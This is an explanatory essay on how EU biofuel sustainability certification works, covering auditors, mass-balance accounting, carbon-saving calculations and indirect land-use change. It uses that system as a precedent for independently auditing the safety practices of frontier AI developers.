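# Biofuel crop certification as a precedent for certifying the safety practices of AI developers

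## How biofuel certification works and what would be certified at an AI developer

Biofuels are transport fuels made from plants, waste oils and other organic matter. The two main biofuels in the European Union are biodiesel, made mostly from vegetable oils, and bioethanol, made from starch and sugar crops. Since 2011 the EU has relied on private organisations, known as voluntary schemes, to vouch that these fuels are sustainable. Each scheme writes a standard. Audit firms, known as certification bodies, then inspect farms, mills and traders on the scheme's behalf and issue certificates to the businesses that pass. The EU's experience with this system is relevant to the newer idea that independent firms should certify the safety practices of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

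### Why the EU attached conditions to biofuel

EU legislators hoped that biofuel would cut greenhouse gas emissions, reduce dependence on imported oil and bring income to rural areas. *Directive 2009/28/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2009) required every member state to draw at least 10% of its transport energy from renewable sources by 2020. *The EU system for the certification of sustainable biofuels* (European Court of Auditors, 2016) notes that, in practice, member states could meet that target only by using large quantities of biofuel.

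Biofuel can help the climate because burning it releases carbon dioxide that the plant took up while it grew, so the cycle as a whole adds little to the atmosphere. But clearing a forest to grow the crop releases carbon stored in the trees and soil. The legislators acknowledged that this loss could cancel the benefit of the fuel, "in some cases by a wide margin". They also worried that their own incentives would lead farmers to plough up land rich in wildlife. By 2012, according to the Court of Auditors, crops for Europe's biofuel covered 7.8 million hectares, 3.5 million of them outside the EU.

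Under the 2009 directive, biofuel had to emit at least 35% less greenhouse gas than fossil fuel. The crop could not come from primary forest, protected areas or highly biodiverse grassland, nor from former forest, wetland or peatland. The cut-off was January 2008, so a field cleared of forest in 2005 could qualify. Farmers inside the EU also had to follow the environmental rules of the common agricultural policy.

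Under the rules set by the European Parliament and Council, fuel that fails these conditions is still legal, but it does not count towards national targets or qualify for national support. A supplier with a quota to fill will therefore pay more for certified fuel than for uncertified fuel, and the legislators relied on that premium to change what farmers and traders do. The EU's carbon market now uses the same approach, requiring plant operators to treat biomass that fails the criteria as if it were fossil fuel (European Commission, *Biomass and other zero-rating under the EU ETS*, 2025).

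A 2015 amendment to the law capped fuel from food crops at 7 of the 10 percentage points. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/2001* (2018) replaced the original directive, and a 2023 amendment updated the criteria, effective May 2025. The minimum carbon saving for biofuel is now 50%, 60% or 65%, depending on when the plant that makes the fuel began operating.

### From the farm to the pump

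For rapeseed grown to make biodiesel, the auditor mainly checks the history of the farm's land, which can be done with maps, records of protected areas and old satellite images. Farms may seek certification as a group, in which case the auditor inspects only a sample. The sample size is usually the square root of the group's size, so 20 inspections cover a group of 400. The Commission also accepts desk checks in place of visits to group members if satellite images and land data give the same level of assurance, a condition set out in the recitals to its 2022 audit rules (reproduced in Europalov's *Kontroll av og kriterier for bærekraftig produksjon av biobrensel*). The Court of Auditors found that under some schemes' standards, a farmer's own declaration could be enough to show compliance with the EU's environmental rules for agriculture.

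The paper trail begins at the first gathering point, typically a grain store or merchant that buys directly from growers. The auditor checks that the store can trace its deliveries to particular farms, that those farms have declared their land eligible, and that the quantities add up. At the next owners, an oil mill and a biodiesel plant, the auditor compares inputs with outputs and reviews the data behind the carbon figure that the plant claims for its fuel. DBFZ, a German biomass research centre, publishes tables of typical inputs and outputs so that auditors can spot a plant with an implausibly high yield.

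A trader who takes possession of the fuel needs a certificate too, and the auditor checks little besides the trader's books. The fuel supplier, last in the chain, blends the biodiesel into ordinary diesel and uses the documents that came with it to show the national authorities that the biodiesel counts. The member state must make sure that valid certificates back the volumes it reports to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

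A biofuel certificate belongs to a business and does not mean that an auditor has approved a particular batch. The European Commission's carbon-market guidance describes a certified business as one "capable of managing the sustainability information". The business itself writes the proof of sustainability that accompanies a batch, declaring its feedstock, origin and carbon saving. The auditor may look at particular batches, but often with only limited assurance, meaning that a lighter check found nothing to suggest an error. The first audit of the business's systems must reach the more demanding level of reasonable assurance. AMA (2026), which runs an Austrian scheme, similarly tells companies that its certification refers to criteria and process steps, not to products.

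### Who oversees whom

In November 2025 Control Union, a German audit firm, issued a *Certificate according to the Revised Renewable Energy Directive (RED III)* (2025) to Bunge France, part of an international grain and oilseed trading group. Control Union was the certification body, and the standard it applied belongs to a voluntary scheme, ISCC EU (International Sustainability and Carbon Certification).

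The European Commission assesses a scheme's rules against the directive and can recognise the scheme for up to five years at a time. ISCC, for example, applied in December 2020, had to amend its rules, and resubmitted them in June 2021. The Commission recognised it for crop-based fuels in April 2022, and under *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/3176* (2024) that part of its recognition lasts until April 2027. A scheme in turn signs contracts with certification bodies, trains their auditors and supervises their work.

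Accreditation adds an outside check on the audit firms, which are called certification bodies. A national accreditation body examines whether each firm is competent and impartial, using an international standard for firms that certify products and processes (ISO/IEC 17065). This check is not yet fully in place. The European Commission postponed the requirement in 2024 because member states needed more time to prepare, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/196* (2025) postponed it again, to 1 January 2027. Member states also supervise the certification bodies and may demand the date, time and place of any audit. The Court of Auditors reported in 2016 that the Commission's own supervision of the schemes had been weak in the early years.

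Each business chooses its certification body and pays it for the audit, and also pays a fee to the scheme. An audit firm that gives clients failing results therefore risks losing them. The European Commission has tried to limit this conflict of interest in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/996* (2022), the main text on how audits work. Certification bodies must be fully independent of the businesses they inspect and should rotate their individual auditors or use a comparable safeguard. A business that applies to a new scheme must disclose any audit it has failed in the previous five years, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

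The Commission is now revising these rules. A draft in circulation in the summer of 2026 would shorten the interval between audits from a year to six months and require businesses to change certification body after three years. Eurogas, a gas industry lobby group, argues in *Revision of EU Sustainability Certification Rules* (2026) that there are too few certification bodies for such a rotation and that rotating the individual auditors is enough. The shortage may well be real, but a firm that rotates its auditors still wants to keep the client.

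When a supplier presents evidence from a recognised scheme, a member state may not require further evidence on the points that the recognition covers. The European Parliament and Council introduced this rule in the first directive in 2009 and kept it in 2018. A member state can, however, ask the Commission to examine a particular source of fuel, and the Commission then has six months to decide whether the state may count that fuel or demand more proof. The rule helps trade because one certificate is accepted in every member state and no government can use paperwork to keep out foreign fuel. But a national official who doubts a batch can do little about it, and one audit firm's mistake can enter the statistics of any member state.

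### A mass-balance example

Chain of custody is the set of records that links a delivered product to its certified origin. RSB, another voluntary scheme, offers its members three options (RSB, 2025). A business can keep each certified batch separate, mix certified batches only with one another, or use mass balance, which allows certified and uncertified material to share a silo as long as the records correctly account for the quantity of each. EU law requires at least a mass balance. Legislators chose it in 2009 because it preserves some physical link between certified farms and the fuel used in Europe without forcing the industry to build separate storage.

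Suppose an oil mill buys 4,000 tonnes of rapeseed over three months, a common accounting period, and 1,000 of those tonnes are certified. All the seed goes into one silo. Pressing yields 0.4 tonnes of oil per tonne of seed, so the mill multiplies each entry in its books by a conversion factor of 0.4. The figures are invented.

| | Certified | Uncertified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapeseed bought | 1,000 t | 3,000 t | 4,000 t |
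| Oil after pressing | 400 t | 1,200 t | 1,600 t |
| Oil sold in the period | 350 t | 1,200 t | 1,550 t |
| Oil left in stock | 50 t | 0 t | 50 t |

The mill could have sold up to 400 tonnes of oil with a proof of sustainability, to any customers it chose. Every tonne in its tank is the same blend, so a customer who pays for 100 certified tonnes receives oil of which, on average, 25 tonnes grew on certified land. The rest of the certified harvest goes to customers who did not pay for it. The rules allow this because the buyer is paying for certified farming somewhere in the supply and has no claim to particular molecules. Rapeseed oil and other fresh vegetable oils may share an account, but used cooking oil generally needs its own, because fuel from waste counts differently towards the targets.

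An auditor with access to the ledgers can catch a mill that oversells. If this mill had issued proofs for 500 tonnes, its books would be off by 100 tonnes. But if the original 1,000 tonnes of seed came with false papers, every later account in the chain would still balance. The International Organization for Standardization cautions in its standard *Chain of custody* that a chain-of-custody system does not by itself establish the conditions under which a product was made.

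### Inputs, outcomes and qualities a buyer cannot check

The auditors mostly check input criteria, which are requirements on what a business uses or does, such as its land, procedures or records. An outcome criterion is a requirement on a measured effect in the world. In farming, "this field was not forest in January 2008" is an input criterion, while "demand for this fuel caused no net loss of forest" would be an outcome criterion. For an AI developer, an input criterion might be that staff tested whether a model could help with biological weapons before releasing it. A matching outcome criterion would limit the harm that people actually did with the model's help.

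The carbon-saving threshold is best understood as only partly an outcome criterion. It sets a numerical limit on emissions, but the business calculates its figure from records and standard values, and no one measures the fuel's actual effect on the atmosphere.

Certificates exist in both fields because buyers cannot check the producer's practices themselves. A motorist soon finds out whether a fuel damages the engine, but can burn biodiesel for years without learning whether the crop grew on cleared forest. Even a laboratory test could not settle this under mass balance, which allows certified and uncertified fuel to be mixed. Economists call such attributes credence qualities, because the buyer has to take them on trust even after the purchase. Much of AI safety is also a credence quality. A company that pays for access to a model soon discovers how well it writes code and will notice some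 everyday failures, but the company cannot see whether the developer tested for rare and severe dangers or how well the model is guarded against theft. A year without a disaster is weak evidence of good practices, since a careless developer may have been lucky. In both markets, much of the damage also falls on people other than the buyer, so the buyer has limited reason to pay for the better product unless the law provides one, as it does with biofuel quotas.

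### What a certificate for an AI developer could cover

An auditor could examine at least four areas of a frontier developer's work. The first is testing, meaning whether staff ran the planned tests on the version they released and whether anyone acted on the results. The second is security, especially who can copy the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model). The third is internal controls, including who may approve a release and what happens when an employee objects. The fourth is whether the developer follows its safety framework, its own published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of risk. EU legislators wrote the minimum criteria that every biofuel certification scheme must apply, whereas an AI developer that writes its own framework can pass by following a lax one. The four areas consist largely of inputs, and researchers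 have already proposed several ways to audit them.

Certification, audit and model evaluation are different activities, though people often use the words loosely. A model evaluation tests a model by giving it tasks and recording what it does, much as a laboratory tests a sample of fuel. The result applies to one version under test conditions and does not measure harm in the world. An audit examines evidence about an organisation or its claims against stated criteria, and can produce a long list of mixed findings. Certification, which may follow an audit, is a formal statement that the organisation meets a standard, usually for a fixed period. Outsiders can rely on it without repeating the work. The results of these activities can differ, since a model might do well in every evaluation while its developer fails the audit because hundreds of employees can download the weights.

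## How a certificate's carbon figure is calculated

Every proof of sustainability gives a carbon saving, the percentage by which the biofuel's emissions are lower than fossil fuel's. Businesses calculate it from farm and factory data, using a formula in EU law. Rapeseed biodiesel is a useful case because its carbon saving is close to the legal minimum, so the choice of data can decide whether a batch qualifies.

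### The formula

Annex V of the renewable energy directive, the European Union's *Rules for Calculating the Greenhouse Gas Impact of Biofuels* (2022), adds up the emissions from each stage of a fuel's life and subtracts certain savings:

E = (e_ec + e_p + e_td + e_u + e_l) − (e_ccr + e_ccs + e_sca)

E is the fuel's total emissions in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy (g/MJ). Under the annex, a gram of methane counts as 25 grams of carbon dioxide and a gram of nitrous oxide as 298. The annex also lists default values that a producer can use instead of its own data.

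| Term | What it covers | Default for rapeseed biodiesel (g/MJ) |
|---|---|---|
| e_ec | Growing the crop, including fertiliser production, farm fuel, drying and nitrous oxide from the soil | 32.0 |
| e_l | Loss of carbon from soil and plants after a change of land use, divided over 20 years | 0 |
| e_p | Processing the seed into oil and the oil into biodiesel | 16.3 |
| e_td | Transport, storage and distribution | 1.8 |
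| e_u | Burning the fuel | 0 |
| e_sca | Saving from extra soil carbon due to better farming | 0 |
| e_ccs | Saving from capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground | 0 |
| e_ccr | Saving from capturing carbon dioxide and selling it in place of fossil carbon dioxide | 0 |
| **E** | **Total** | **50.1** |

Burning the fuel counts as zero because the plant absorbed carbon as it grew. The annex leaves that uptake out of the cultivation term to avoid crediting it twice. The largest single item is nitrous oxide, which soil microbes make from nitrogen fertiliser, at 17.6 of the 32.0 grams for cultivation.

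Some of the numbers depend on accounting conventions. Pressing rapeseed leaves a protein-rich meal that farmers feed to animals, and the annex requires the emissions to be split between oil and meal according to their energy content. Splitting them by price would produce a different figure for the same field and mill. Waste counts as free of emissions until it is collected, which is the main reason biodiesel from used cooking oil has a default saving of 84%.

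### From emissions to a saving

The saving compares the biofuel with a fixed value for fossil fuel, 94 g/MJ:

Saving = (94 − E) / 94

For rapeseed biodiesel, the default result is (94 − 50.1) / 94, or 47%. The legal minimum is 50% for the oldest production plants, 60% for newer ones and 65% for the newest. These minimums correspond to ceilings of 47.0, 37.6 and 32.9 g/MJ, so the default value of 50.1 g/MJ exceeds all three. For the newest plants, the default value for cultivation alone would leave only 0.9 g/MJ for processing and transport.

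A producer of rapeseed biodiesel therefore has to replace at least some of the defaults with lower figures. The annex also lists "typical" values. For rapeseed, these differ from the defaults only in processing, where the typical value is 11.7 grams and the default is 16.3. The default is deliberately cautious, which gives an efficient plant a reason to submit its own data.

A model produces the defaults. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, describes the data behind them in *Definition of input data to assess GHG default emissions from biofuels* (2019). The values above come from the June 2022 text of the annex, and the Commission has since proposed new ones. The environmental group Bellona welcomed the proposal's scientific basis in its consultation response, *Revision of Biofuel, Bioliquid, and Biomass Fuel Production Pathway Values and Methodologies*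 (2026).

### What a producer's own figures change

Suppose a biodiesel plant can show from its energy bills and chemical purchases that processing emits 11.7 g/MJ. With no change on the farm, its total falls to 45.5 g/MJ and its saving rises to 52%, which is enough for an old plant to qualify.

For the farm, the calculation starts with inputs per hectare and divides them by the harvest. The main data are the yield, the amount and type of fertiliser, lime, pesticides, diesel, and electricity for drying. Take a field that receives 180 kg of nitrogen per hectare and yields 3 tonnes of dry seed. Assume that 1% of the nitrogen leaves the soil as nitrous oxide. The figures are invented, but the steps follow the standard method:

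- 1% of 180 kg is 1.8 kg of nitrogen, which corresponds to 2.83 kg of nitrous oxide (the gas weighs 44/28 times as much as the nitrogen in it).
- At 265 grams of carbon dioxide per gram, the weight used in newer calculations, this equals 750 kg per hectare, or 250 kg per tonne of seed.
- If a tonne of seed makes 15,000 MJ of biodiesel and 60% of the emissions fall on the fuel, with the rest on the meal, the result is 10 g/MJ.

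If the farmer grows the same crop with 150 kg of nitrogen, the figure falls to 8.3 grams. The farmer reports only the amount of nitrogen and the size of the harvest. The 1% comes from a reference table, and the actual soil may release half or twice as much.

Many producers need no data from individual farms, because the European Parliament and Council let them use regional averages instead of the default value for cultivation. The European Commission (2026) published a value for Latvia of 705 grams per kilogram of dry rapeseed, valid until April 2031. Fehrenbach, Köppen and Wehrle (2025), in *Report on typical GHG emission values*, calculated values for 38 German regions for the national environment agency. The values for rapeseed ranged from 362 grams in Saxony-Anhalt to 531 in Saarland and averaged 430.

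The next table converts these values using the same round assumptions as the nitrogen example and adds the default values for processing and transport. The results are rough, and a small change in the assumptions would turn a narrow pass into a fail.

| Source of cultivation value | Cultivation (g/MJ) | Total (g/MJ) | Saving | Highest minimum met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex V default | 32.0 | 50.1 | 47% | None |
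| Latvia | 28.2 | 46.3 | 51% | 50% |
| Saarland | 21.2 | 39.3 | 58% | 50% |
| German average | 17.2 | 35.3 | 62% | 60% |
| Saxony-Anhalt | 14.5 | 32.6 | 65% | 65% |

A regional value is the same for a careful farmer and a wasteful one. It also depends on other models. Fehrenbach and colleagues took yields from official statistics, but Germany has no reliable statistics on how much fertiliser each crop receives in each region, so they estimated fertiliser use from the amounts considered necessary under German fertiliser rules. They assumed that farmers fertilise energy crops like any others. Their diesel figures came from a calculator that assumes the same machinery and field sizes everywhere.

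The nitrous oxide factors are based on 676 field measurements at 43 places in Germany. The factors describe typical conditions in a broad climatic zone, not the field where a particular batch grew. Better measurements can also lower the official figure, which favours the producer. Fehrenbach and colleagues arrived at lower values for rapeseed than Germany's first regional report in 2010, mainly because of the new method for nitrous oxide. Changing the rate used to convert nitrous oxide to its carbon dioxide equivalent from 298 to 265 also cuts the nitrous oxide item by 11%, even if the soil emits the same amount.

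The rule for manure shows how a correctly calculated carbon figure can encourage bad farming choices. Manure counts as a residue, so producing it adds no emissions to the figure, while producing synthetic fertiliser does. In Weser-Ems, a livestock region in north-western Germany, wheat yields are poor for the amount of fertiliser used, but the plentiful manure more than offsets this in the carbon figure. Fehrenbach and colleagues warn that the rule could draw biofuel crops into such regions and indirectly support large-scale livestock farming. The calculation leaves out the water pollution that surplus manure causes.

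Soil carbon is the only term that the European Union rules explicitly allow to be measured in the field. A producer can claim a saving when farmers plough less, plant cover crops or spread compost, if there is solid evidence that soil carbon has risen or can reasonably be expected to have risen. That evidence can come from soil samples taken before cultivation and again at intervals of several years. Until the second sample, the producer estimates the gain from experiments elsewhere or from a soil model, so the fuel may be sold and burned long before the estimate can be checked.

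### Why nobody measures the saving on the farm

For part of the supply chain, calculation is as good as measurement. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, note that a regulator can project carbon dioxide emissions accurately from inputs, without detectors. A plant's gas bill is therefore good evidence of what its boiler emits, but fertiliser invoices are much weaker evidence of what a field emits. If a field released twice the default amount of nitrous oxide, the emissions saving would be 28%, and if it released half, 56%. A producer using the defaults would report 47% in either case.

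A few samples can't show how much a farm emits, because emissions and soil carbon vary too much. Nitrous oxide escapes in bursts, often after rain or fertilising, and spots a few metres apart can emit very different amounts. Even after researchers average their measurements over large areas, the German emission factors differ 2.3-fold between regions. Soil carbon also varies from place to place, and one year's change is tiny compared with the stock already in the ground.

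Measuring a field's emissions properly would also cost too much. At the yields used above, a ten-hectare field produces about 12 tonnes of oil. Technicians would have to place gas chambers on the field throughout the year and analyse the samples, which would probably cost more than the oil is worth, and certainly more than the small premium that certified oil earns.

A supplier needs the proof of sustainability when it sells the fuel, but changes in soil carbon take years to show. Regulators could withhold part of the payment until later measurements came in, but the farm might have changed hands or gone back to deep ploughing by then.

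Weather makes it hard to say what the farmer achieved. If drought cuts the harvest in the earlier example from 3 tonnes to 2.4 after the farmer has spread the fertiliser, the calculated nitrous oxide rises from 10 to 12.5 g/MJ, although the farmer did nothing differently. A wet spring could likewise raise the real emissions. The German regional values reduce these swings by averaging over five years, but they also hide differences between farmers.

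Finally, the oil can no longer be traced to a field once a grain store mixes seed from many farms under mass balance. An excellent measured result from one farm would reach the fuel supplier only as an entry in the accounts. Measurement would make the original claim more reliable, but every later buyer would still depend on the paperwork.

### The land-status rule

The ban on crops from forest, wetland and other protected land converted since January 2008 is a partial exception. An auditor can check whether a plot was converted by comparing satellite images from around that date with recent ones, and a journalist or a competitor can repeat the check without access to the farmer's records.

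The method works best for forest. Satellite images are less reliable for telling an old meadow from temporary grass, and they rarely show whether a grassland is rich in species. The auditor also needs the boundaries of the plot. Most importantly, the check covers only the land where the certified crop grew. A farmer can grow rapeseed for fuel on an old field and clear new land for wheat, and demand for biofuel can also lead to land clearing in another country.

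Some changes of land use remain legal, such as ploughing up grassland that is not highly biodiverse. The producer must then add the lost carbon to the fuel's emissions:

e_l = (CS_R − CS_A) × 3.664 × 1/20 × 1/P − e_B

CS_R is the carbon stored per hectare under the earlier land use, and CS_A is the carbon stored per hectare under the present one. The factor 3.664 converts carbon into carbon dioxide, and P is the fuel energy yielded per hectare per year. The last term, e_B, is a bonus of 29 g/MJ for crops grown on restored, severely degraded land. Legislators set the bonus as an incentive. Carbon stocks on the land must rise steadily, but the producer does not have to show a gain of 29 g/MJ.

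A modest loss of carbon from the land is enough to disqualify the fuel. If ploughing releases 10 tonnes of carbon per hectare and the land yields 45,000 MJ of biodiesel a year, this adds about 41 g/MJ to the fuel's emissions, or 24 after part is allocated to the meal. Even rapeseed with the low Saxony-Anhalt value would then save only about 39%. A satellite image can show that someone ploughed the grassland, but the amount of carbon released is again modelled, under Commission guidelines.

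The emissions added for converting land also expire. The calculation compares the current land use with the use in January 2008 or 20 years before the harvest, whichever is later. A crop harvested in 2030 on grassland ploughed up in 2009 will therefore have no conversion emissions added to its figure. The ban on converting forest has a fixed date, so it does not lapse in this way.

### When should a rule target results?

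Coglianese and Lazer distinguish three kinds of regulation. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm decide how to meet it. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or working methods. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own risks and draw up a plan to control them. American meat processors, for example, must identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits for each and keep records.

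In their analysis, the best choice depends on how much it costs the government to measure results and how similar the firms are. Where measurement is cheap, performance rules usually work best because each firm can look for the cheapest solution. Where measurement is costly but firms are alike and their technology is stable, the government can prescribe a method that suits nearly all of them. Management rules make most sense where results are hard to measure and firms differ widely or change quickly, as is plausibly the case for frontier AI developers.

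Rapeseed farms also fit it fairly well, since soils and climates differ and emissions are expensive to measure. Yet the EU has mostly chosen other kinds of rule. Its land ban and its environmental rules for farmers prescribe where and how to farm, while the minimum carbon saving looks like a performance rule. Coglianese and Lazer would accept a result calculated from inputs if the projection were accurate. By that test, the minimum saving is a real performance rule for the biodiesel plant's boiler, but on the farm it works more like a rule about fertiliser, because a farmer who buys less nitrogen or switches to manure improves the carbon figure whatever the soil then emits.

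There is a good case for judging farmers by their practices. An inspector can check invoices and field records in a day. Farmers know the requirements before sowing, which makes it easier to borrow money or sign a supply contract. A rule about practices also doesn't penalize anyone for a drought. Payment by measured emissions would expose small farms to risks they can neither control nor easily insure against.

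However, a uniform practice can be wasteful on one farm and inadequate on another. Coglianese and Lazer make this criticism of technology rules in general, and add that such rules give firms little reason to look for better methods. Drained peat, for example, releases large amounts of nitrous oxide as the old plant matter decays, even if the farmer fertilises as carefully as a neighbour on mineral soil. Fehrenbach and colleagues calculated separate values for peat and similar soils, but left open how to ensure that producers use the right ones.

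Management rules alone would not solve the problem. A firm with little to gain from a public goal may write the plan that costs it least, so the regulator has to judge both the plan and whether the firm follows it. Private auditors would have the same conflict of interest as biofuel auditors, and Coglianese and Lazer expect them to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, found that such strategies can improve firms' environmental record, but considered the gains too small or unreliable for environmental policy to rely mainly on them.

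Regulators can combine the approaches. The US Department of Agriculture requires meat processors to have safety plans and also tests samples of meat for *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. It does not rely on the tests alone, because they cover few samples and some meat must ship before the results arrive. A biofuel regulator could likewise measure emissions on a random sample of certified farms and use the results to correct the emission factors, without making any one farmer's income depend on whether the spring was wet.

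### Farm payments for measured results

Some public schemes do pay farmers for results, though the best-known examples concern wildlife rather than greenhouse gases. In 2000 the German state of Baden-Württemberg began paying for grassland where at least four kinds of wildflower from a list of 28 were growing. In the Burren, a limestone region in western Ireland, trained advisers scored species-rich pastures out of ten, and farmers with higher scores received more money. The Irish programme also helped pay for work likely to raise the score, such as clearing scrub.

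A trained person could see the results of these schemes by walking across the field. Plants respond to grazing and fertiliser within a few years, so farmers could learn what worked and benefit from it while the scheme was still running. The money went directly from public funds to land managers, so no one had to trace a product through a chain of traders. The schemes still needed trained assessors or spot checks, and an agreed list of indicators. No comparably visible and inexpensive sign shows how much nitrous oxide the soil of a rapeseed field has released.

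## Indirect land-use change, an effect no farm audit can see

A farm can pass every check on its own land and still cause someone to clear forest in another country. If its rapeseed used to go into cooking oil and now goes into diesel, food manufacturers need oil from somewhere else, and some of it may come from newly cleared land. This effect is called indirect land-use change, or ILUC.

### A worked example

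Suppose a certified farm grows 100 hectares of rapeseed, which yield 300 tonnes of seed a year, and that seed is pressed into 120 tonnes of oil. The farmer stops selling to a food buyer and sells to a biodiesel plant instead. The meal left after pressing still goes to livestock, so the food market has to replace only the oil.

With 120 tonnes less oil on the food market, the price rises slightly. Suppose consumers respond by using 20 tonnes less, and farmers elsewhere get another 30 tonnes from land they already work. The remaining 70 tonnes come from new oil palm plantations, which yield 3.5 tonnes of oil per hectare and so take up 20 hectares. Five of those hectares were forest, and the other 15 were old farmland holding little carbon.

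The European Commission's *The status of production expansion of relevant food and feed crops worldwide* (2026) gives an average loss of 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare per year when crops replace forest or other carbon-rich land. At that rate, five of the 20 hectares add 125 tonnes a year. The farm's crop makes about 4.5 million MJ of biodiesel, so this adds 28 g of carbon dioxide per MJ. If the certificate showed a carbon saving of 60%, the real saving would be about 30%. If ten of the 20 hectares had been forest, the real saving would be about 1%.

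These figures are invented, except for the yields and the Commission's average. They show how much depends on quantities that no one on the farm knows, such as how much consumers cut back and what grew on the new land before.

### Why the auditor finds nothing

The auditor in this example compares old and new satellite images of 100 hectares of cropland and correctly passes the farm. Someone in another country cleared the forest to grow a different crop. That person was responding to a world price and has probably never heard of the farm.

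The area under soy in South America grew from 26.4 to 55.1 million hectares between 2000 and 2019, according to research that the European Commission reviewed. Much of the new soy was planted on pasture, and ranchers then moved their cattle to newly cleared land. A soy field on former pasture that was already open before 2008 passes the land-status check, even if the cattle that grazed there were moved to land that used to be forest.

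Even an audit of every farm in the world would show only where people had cleared land, not how much they would have cleared if Europe had burned less vegetable oil. That depends on total demand, and a single farm's share of it is far too small to detect. The European Court of Auditors criticised the certification system in 2016 for omitting indirect land-use change, but stricter farm inspections could not have measured it.

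An audit of one AI developer would miss a similar effect. If a careful developer's release led a rival to shorten its own testing, an auditor could inspect the careful developer thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

### Estimates from economic models

Researchers estimate the effect by running a model of world agriculture twice, once with extra demand for biofuel and once without. They multiply the difference in land use between the two runs by the carbon lost per hectare, then spread the total over 20 or 30 years of fuel production to get a figure in g/MJ.

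Timothy Searchinger and colleagues (2008) brought the issue to wide attention with *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land-Use Change*. They modelled an increase of 56 billion litres in American maize ethanol and found that farmers worldwide would bring 10.8 million hectares into cultivation. They inferred the type of land from what farmers in each region had converted in the 1990s. Maize ethanol emitted 20% less than petrol when land-use change was excluded, but nearly twice as much as petrol when it was included, because land clearing added 104 g/MJ.

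*Effects of US Maize Ethanol on Global Land Use and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Thomas Hertel and colleagues, 2010) estimated 27 g/MJ for the same fuel, about a quarter of the Searchinger team's figure. Hertel's model allowed higher prices to raise yields, while Searchinger's team had assumed that the poorer quality of newly farmed land would cancel any such gain. Both assumptions are hard to test because better seed and good weather also raise yields.

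The European Commission paid for two major studies of its own policy. *Assessing the Land Use Change Consequences of European Biofuel Policies* (Laborde 2011) used MIRAGE, a model of the whole world economy. In 2015, EU legislators put average values from this study for three groups of crops in an annex to the law. *The land use change impact of biofuels consumed in the EU* (Valin et al. 2015) used GLOBIOM, which covers only farming, forestry and bioenergy but represents land in much finer detail. Valin and colleagues added demand for fuel from one crop at a time and used the model to find the cheapest way for the world's producers to meet it.

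| Crop | Value in EU law, from MIRAGE (g/MJ) | GLOBIOM (g/MJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil palm | 55 | 231 |
| Soy | 55 | 150 |
| Rapeseed | 55 | 65 |
| Sunflower | 55 | 63 |
| Wheat | 12 | 34 |
| Sugar cane | 13 | 17 |
| Sugar beet | 13 | 15 |
| Maize | 12 | 14 |

Both models give the oil crops much higher values than the sugar and starch crops, but their values for palm differ fourfold. GLOBIOM's is so high mainly because plantations in Indonesia and Malaysia spread onto peat, which releases carbon dioxide for decades after it is drained. The legal value also does not show the uncertainty within MIRAGE, where the plausible range for oil crops ran from 33 to 66.

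These differences matter because the figures are large compared with the savings on the certificates. In Saxony-Anhalt, the best German region in the earlier calculation, rapeseed biodiesel emitted 32.6 g/MJ, a saving of 65%. Adding the legal value of 55 g/MJ cuts the saving to 7%. Adding GLOBIOM's 65 g/MJ makes the fuel's emissions about 4% higher than fossil diesel's.

A low estimate isn't always good news either, because it may depend on people eating less as food prices rise. Part of the diverted crop then never has to be replaced, and the models count this as a saving in land. *Do biofuel policies seek to cut emissions by cutting food?* (Searchinger et al., 2015) found that the main government models relied on this effect for the benefits they attributed to ethanol.

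A regulator can still choose a number and use it. California adds a fixed amount for land-use change to each crop-based fuel's carbon score, for example 19.8 g/MJ for maize ethanol. EU legislators decided against this and use the values in the annex only for reporting. These values cannot cause a batch of biodiesel to fail, and they are not counted in the carbon saving on its proof of sustainability.

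### A cap on fuel from food crops

The EU first responded by limiting the share of transport energy that could come from food-crop fuel. The Commission proposed a limit of 5% in 2012, and legislators settled on 7% in 2015. Since the 2018 directive, each member state's limit has been its own 2020 share plus one percentage point, up to a maximum of 7%. A government can set a lower limit, and can be stricter with oil crops than with other food crops.

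A cap works without agreement on the size of the effect. Legislators only had to accept that more crop fuel means more pressure on land. The cap is crude because it counts maize ethanol the same as an equal amount of energy from palm oil, although GLOBIOM's estimates of the effect differ more than fifteenfold between the two. It also gives individual farmers no reason to change their practices.

### The high-risk formula

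The second answer distinguishes between crops. Under a Commission regulation from 2019, a feedstock is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The area under the crop worldwide must be growing by more than 1% and more than 100,000 hectares a year. And more than 10% of that growth must be on land with a high carbon stock, after an adjustment:

x_hcs = (x_f + 2.6 × x_p) / PF

Here x_f is the share of the expansion on forest, and x_p is the share on wetland, including peat. Peat has a weight of 2.6 because converting it releases more carbon. PF is a productivity factor, which favours crops that yield a lot of energy per hectare and so need less land.

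To get the inputs, consultants working for the European Commission laid maps of where each crop grows over maps of peatland and satellite maps of tree loss up to 2021. The global map for most crops is coarse, with cells of ten by ten kilometres, and dates from 2010, though the consultants used images with a resolution of 30 metres for palm oil in Indonesia and Malaysia.

The next table applies the formula to data in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/807* (2026), using the productivity factors the Commission proposed at the same time.

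| Crop | Yearly growth in area | Growth on forest (x_f) | Growth on wetland (x_p) | PF | Result | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil palm | 3.4% | 27.1% | 13.7% | 2.2 | 28.5% | Yes |
| Soy | 1.3% | 14.1% | 0% | 1.0 | 14.1% | Yes |
| Sugar cane | −0.4% | 16.1% | 0% | 1.9 | 8.5% | No |
| Maize | 1.4% | 7.0% | 0% | 2.0 | 3.5% | No |
| Rapeseed | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0% | No |

For palm, the calculation is (27.1 + 2.6 × 13.7) / 2.2. For soy it is simply 14.1 / 1.

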